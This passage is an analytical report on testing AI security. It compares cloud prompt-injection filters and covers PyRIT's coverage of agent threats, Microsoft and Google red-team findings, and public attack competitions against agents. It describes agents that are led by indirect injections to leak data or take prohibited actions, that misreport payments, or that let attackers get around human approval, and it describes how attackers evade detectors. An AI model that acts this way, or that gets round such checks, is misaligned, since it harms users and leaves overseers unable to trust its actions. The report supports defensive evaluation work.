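In a second test, each cloud filter blocked 95% to 97% of attacks generated by promptfoo. Wavestone doesn't name the dataset, date the test or quantify the delays. It lists prices of $0.10 per million tokens for Model Armor after a free allowance, $0.15 per million characters for Bedrock and $0.38 per million characters for Azure. At about four characters per token, Model Armor cost a sixth as much as Bedrock.

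GuardionAI's undated table gives much lower detection rates:

| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate | Median delay | Delay at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 27.9% | 2.4% | 169 ms | 204 ms |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 381 ms | 1,549 ms |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 445 ms | 892 ms |
| ModernGuard (GuardionAI's own) | 84.6% | 16.3% | 129 ms | 185 ms |

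Bedrock caught the most attacks of the three in Wavestone's test and the fewest in GuardionAI's. The results for Azure also conflict. Even with no false positives, a filter must detect at least 67% of attacks to reach an F1 of 80%, but GuardionAI measured a detection rate of 27.9% for Azure.

Bedrock tends to score higher than Azure in other vendors' tests. Lakera's *PINT Benchmark* gives Bedrock a February 2025 score of 92.8% and lists Azure's Prompt Shields below a filter that scored 88.7%. Its test set has 3,007 English inputs, including harmless ones written to cause false alarms. Fiddler's *2025 benchmarks report* gives Bedrock an F1 of 0.92 on jailbreaks. NeuralTrust reports that, in its 2026 test of 21,600 prompts in nine languages, its own filter's jailbreak detection rate was 18 percentage points higher than Bedrock's and 59 points higher than Azure's.

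For *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had people label the inputs. Their company's filter caught 96.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless inputs, the lowest false positive rate in the comparison. Bedrock and Azure must therefore have wrongly flagged more than 9.6% of harmless inputs, whereas GuardionAI measured 0.3% for Bedrock and 2.4% for Azure.

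GuardionAI, Lakera, Fiddler, NeuralTrust and Li's company each rank their own filter first, though they can't all have the best one. Each vendor chose the prompts for its own test and probably trained its filter on similar ones.

### Why the results disagree and go out of date

A filter's threshold affects every figure in these comparisons. When Wavestone made Bedrock and Model Armor more sensitive, both caught more attacks but blocked more harmless prompts. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), from the filter vendor Enkrypt AI, likewise reports that stronger security often makes a service less usable. In GuardionAI's table, ModernGuard's false positive rate was more than three times that of any cloud filter, so some of its lead may come from a more sensitive threshold. NeuralTrust's comparison is fairer in this respect because it matches the false positive rates.

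F1 scores also depend on the share of test prompts that are attacks, which GuardionAI's figures imply was nearly 60%. If attacks made up 1% of the traffic and the detection and false positive rates stayed the same, GuardionAI's own filter, ModernGuard, would no longer be first. Azure's F1 would be 15%, ModernGuard's 9%, Bedrock's 8% and Model Armor's 4%.

Testers also disagree about what counts as an attack. AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry* lists jailbreaks, prompt injections and prompt leakage as separate categories, each with its own score. Li's team also counts the abuse of an agent's tools and requests for hateful or violent content. When a filter flags an attempt to extract a chatbot's instructions, its score rises if the test set labels the attempt an attack and falls if the test set labels it a harmless question.

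Public test prompts can end up in a filter's training data. Unusually, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a small open filter, reports how much of this overlap it found: at least 21.3% of one public prompt set and 27.1% of a set of Russian prompt injections. The filter caught 99.9% of the Russian injections, while the three other filters shown alongside it caught between 74% and 91%. The known overlap alone can't explain that score, because the filter must also have caught nearly all the other prompts, though those may closely resemble ones it was trained on. Customers usually can't check a cloud filter for such overlap because they don't have its training data.

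Updates can make even a careful comparison obsolete. When Model Armor changed versions in September 2026, all earlier tests of its "Stable" label became out of date. Lakera's table gives the date of each score, but some are from June 2024 and others from February 2025, so a filter may rank higher partly because Lakera tested it later. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* is stricter, treating two scores as comparable only if they come from the same revision of the dataset and meet several other conditions.

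Published rankings agree so little that they are a poor basis for choosing among the three filters. A company would learn more by running its own prompts through all three in the same week and comparing their detection rates at the same false positive rate.

### What PyRIT can test in an agent

The Cloud Security Alliance published an evaluation of PyRIT in June 2026, in a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, a security community. The evaluators connected PyRIT to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and to Azure's OpenAI service, and compared its features with the alliance's own guide to testing agents:

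| Threat | Can PyRIT test it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Talking an agent into using permissions it doesn't have | Yes | The tester has to write suitable prompts |
| Changing an agent's goal gradually | Yes | The tester has to plan the escalation |
| Planting false memories | Yes | PyRIT sees only the model's answers |
| Misusing tools | Partly | PyRIT can't observe the tool calls |
| Changes in behaviour over a long task | Partly | PyRIT has no built-in way to detect them |
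| Changes in an agent's internal state | No | The team needs data from the agent's own software |
| Attacks on several agents working together | No | PyRIT tests one target at a time |

The limit on tools matters most for prompt injection. An agent might make a payment and then reply that it can't, or say it made a payment when it didn't. PyRIT would misjudge both cases if it read only the reply. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends connecting PyRIT to a simulated environment or to the agent's tools, but this takes extra programming.

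The evaluators also found PyRIT hard for beginners. It has no official library of ready-made attack patterns, and the tester has to find an attacking model that will write hostile prompts, since many won't. PyRIT exports detailed logs but doesn't turn them into a report.

The evaluation is more useful as a list of features than as a measurement. It rates PyRIT's support for testing an agent's answers at 80% and for testing the whole system at 40%, but these figures appear to be the evaluators' judgments. It also includes results for 20 prompts about false memories, one of which succeeded, and 20 about misused tools, none of which did. These results appear under the heading of expected output, so they may be examples rather than measurements.

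The false-memory test is also narrower than its name suggests, because it doesn't store anything in the agent's memory beforehand. Many of the prompts claim that something happened earlier, such as an administrator granting permission, while others describe a false situation or give an order. The plan's target is for fewer than 5% of attacks to succeed, but confirming that would take about 60 independent attacks without a success, and the test has only 20 prompts.

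## Reports from red teams and practitioners

Microsoft set up a team in 2018 to attack its own AI systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations on over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of these products were applications and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three quarters of the targets were built around a model, whereas many of the experiments described earlier tested a model alone or with a single filter.

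### What Microsoft's and Google's red teams found

Microsoft's team tested manually at first and later wrote PyRIT to automate more of the work. Automation let the team cover more risks and repeat each prompt many times, in case it worked only occasionally.

People still had to decide which failures to look for and judge many of the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider models unreliable judges of answers on specialised subjects such as medicine. They also want testers who know the local language and culture, and want people to assess how a chatbot responds to a user in distress.

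Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, but they don't say in what share of operations.

Their case studies are more informative. In one, a model that accepts both text and images resisted harmful instructions much better in text than in an image. Microsoft's managed testing service uses only text, so it would have missed this. In another, an attacker could upload a file to exploit an outdated video-processing component, a weakness that no test of the model's answers would have found.

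Google's red team begins each exercise by defining an attacker's goals and abilities. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, compare attacking an AI system to social engineering, because the tester tries to persuade a model instead of looking for a bug in its code. They write that the vast majority of security problems appear only after developers build the model into a product and allow it to act. After an exercise, the red team compares its log with what Google's defenders noticed. This tests whether anyone would detect an attack, which an attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure. Fabian and Rosenblatt give no figures for detection or successful attacks.

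In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories of failure after a year of attacks on deployed agents. It reports that Microsoft's testers exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other weakness.

Both companies' accounts suggest that a team should test the finished product as well as the model. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment supports this, since most of their successful attacks failed in a different harness.

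### Automated and manual attacks on one platform

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared automated and manual attacks on Crucible, a public platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Its challenges include making a chatbot reveal a secret or misuse a database it can search. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Only 2% of the attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried, a gap between one try and many as large as in laboratory tests.

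People who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. This doesn't prove that automation caused the difference. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, and people who can write an attack script are probably more skilled or more persistent. The researchers also classified sessions as automated based partly on the number of attempts.

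Users also chose when to automate. Mulla and colleagues point out that few people would write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. That may be why successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, while automated ones took 11.6. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to manual or automated attacks and give them equal time.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising approaches and then use software to try many variations. This is plausible and fits Perez and colleagues' finding that people and software discover different failures. However, users who combined manual and automated methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9%. Some who combined methods may have turned to automation only after getting stuck, so their lower rate isn't strong evidence against the combination.

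### A public competition against agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents that ran on 22 language models. The organisers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and each scenario had a rule for what counted as a successful attack. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

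That is about 3.4% of attempts. The competition's published ASR is 12.7% because it counts user sessions, and one session can include several attempts. The rate was much higher for indirect injections than for direct attacks:

| Type of failure | ASR per session, direct attacks | ASR per session, indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a goal that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0% | No figure |
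| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The scenarios differed between the two kinds of attack, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Even so, a team that attacks its agent only through the chat window would probably underestimate the risk.

Every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested. The organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With 10 to 100 attacks, most failed on nearly all of them. Because every attack had already worked on some model, the figures measure how well existing attacks transfer, not how often a new attacker would succeed.

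Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, and Nguyen and colleagues also found no simple trend among their models. The exact rates are out of date because newer models have since replaced those in the competition.

An automated judge first decided whether each attack had succeeded, and participants could appeal to human experts. Because participants won prizes for successes, they had good reason to appeal rejections but none to appeal wrongly accepted attacks. The published number of successes may therefore be somewhat too high.

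### How attackers evade deployed detectors

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack deployed systems use much simpler methods than researchers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The rest included the pages with cropped, masked or blurred images mentioned at the start, tricks that attackers have used for decades. For this detector, adding recent pages to the training data might have prevented more errors than adversarial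 training.

The sample has an important gap because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. A good gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits did. A phishing page that fooled the detector this way would have passed as harmless, and no expert would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

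A second case study describes Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. The attacker doesn't get an immediate result and can't tell which layer produced it. Black-box attacks that need an answer to each of thousands of queries may be impossible against such a system.

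Query counts also don't measure the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. A criminal whose pages stay online for only a few hours might prefer the faster approach.

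Researchers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included labor costs.

### The case for gradient tests

The usual reply is that a gradient test measures the worst case. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A bank that tests only against last year's attacks won't know how its model would handle a better one.

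Attackers may also find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the ones that work best. A gradient attack works in much the same way, but uses the gradient to help choose the most useful changes. A gradient test can therefore quickly reveal weaknesses that a patient attacker might find by trial and error.

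In a passage that Boing Boing (2019) quotes, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues write that errors found through optimisation are still errors and worth removing if possible. They present this as a reason to treat such research as a way of improving models rather than mainly as security work.

A gradient test searches for the worst case only among changes within a size limit, and an attacker who crops a logo doesn't keep to that limit. Gradient tests therefore can't replace tests with crude edits.

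*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that, for models that monitor network traffic for intrusions, most defences against gradient attacks take substantial resources and bring little benefit. Outsiders can't see these models' gradients or easily query them, and changing one feature of the traffic often forces changes in others. The paper treats simple changes that need no knowledge of the model as the more practical threat. This seems right for a private detector that gives attackers no feedback, but it is less convincing for a model whose parameters are public, since anyone can compute its gradients.

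A team with limited time should therefore start with crude edits to inputs and attacks found in its own logs. It can then add a gradient test if attackers could obtain the model or a good substitute, or if one missed attack would cause serious harm.

### How many organisations test their models

The best-known early survey is from Microsoft. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on these systems.

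Ten organisations said data poisoning was the attack that would affect them most, and only two said adversarial examples. Each organisation could pick only one attack, but the published counts add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations. At least one count is therefore wrong, though the error doesn't change the main result.

Ten of the organisations used machine learning as a cloud service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. The providers' current documentation gives little support for that expectation.

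The survey's percentages don't describe companies in 2026, because it predates ChatGPT, left out start-ups and included an unusually large share of organisations in security-sensitive fields.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Matching defences to perceived threats may be a sensible use of money, but an organisation that can't detect attacks may wrongly conclude that it doesn't face any. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) notes that academics often study models in isolation, while companies use them as parts of larger systems. Microsoft's and Google's red teams make much the same point.

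*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes newer interviews with industry professionals about their security concerns and policies. However, no recent survey appears to give the share of organisations that run adversarial tests. Anyone who quotes such a share should give its source and explain what counted as a test.

The definition matters because companies can use "red teaming" to mean anything from an afternoon of typing rude questions into a chatbot to a month of paid specialists attacking the whole product. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found significant disagreement about what the term means, and argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A useful survey would ask which systems an organisation attacked in the past year, what methods it used, and whether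 the results delayed a release.

### Failures that go unreported

The lack of gradient attacks in a public database is weak evidence that they don't happen, because companies can't report attacks they don't notice and have reasons not to disclose the ones they do. Fabian and Rosenblatt say real attacks on AI have fortunately been rare so far. Their statement carries more weight because Google sees a great deal of hostile traffic, but Google can also miss attacks.

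Red teams also choose which cases to publish, so readers of a report on five successful attacks can't tell how many others failed. Teams tend to examine products that seem risky, so even their complete results would not give the failure rate of an average product. The data from Crucible and the agent competition include failed attempts, but the participants were volunteers attacking simulated targets, often for prizes.

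Most of these reports come from companies that sell related products. Microsoft and Google sell AI products and filters, while Dreadnode and Gray Swan sell AI-security products. Conclusions that help a company's sales, such as Dreadnode's finding that automation has a large advantage, need the most independent checking. Microsoft's conclusion that automated tools still need people is easier to believe, because the company offers an automated testing service and would gain more from claiming the opposite.
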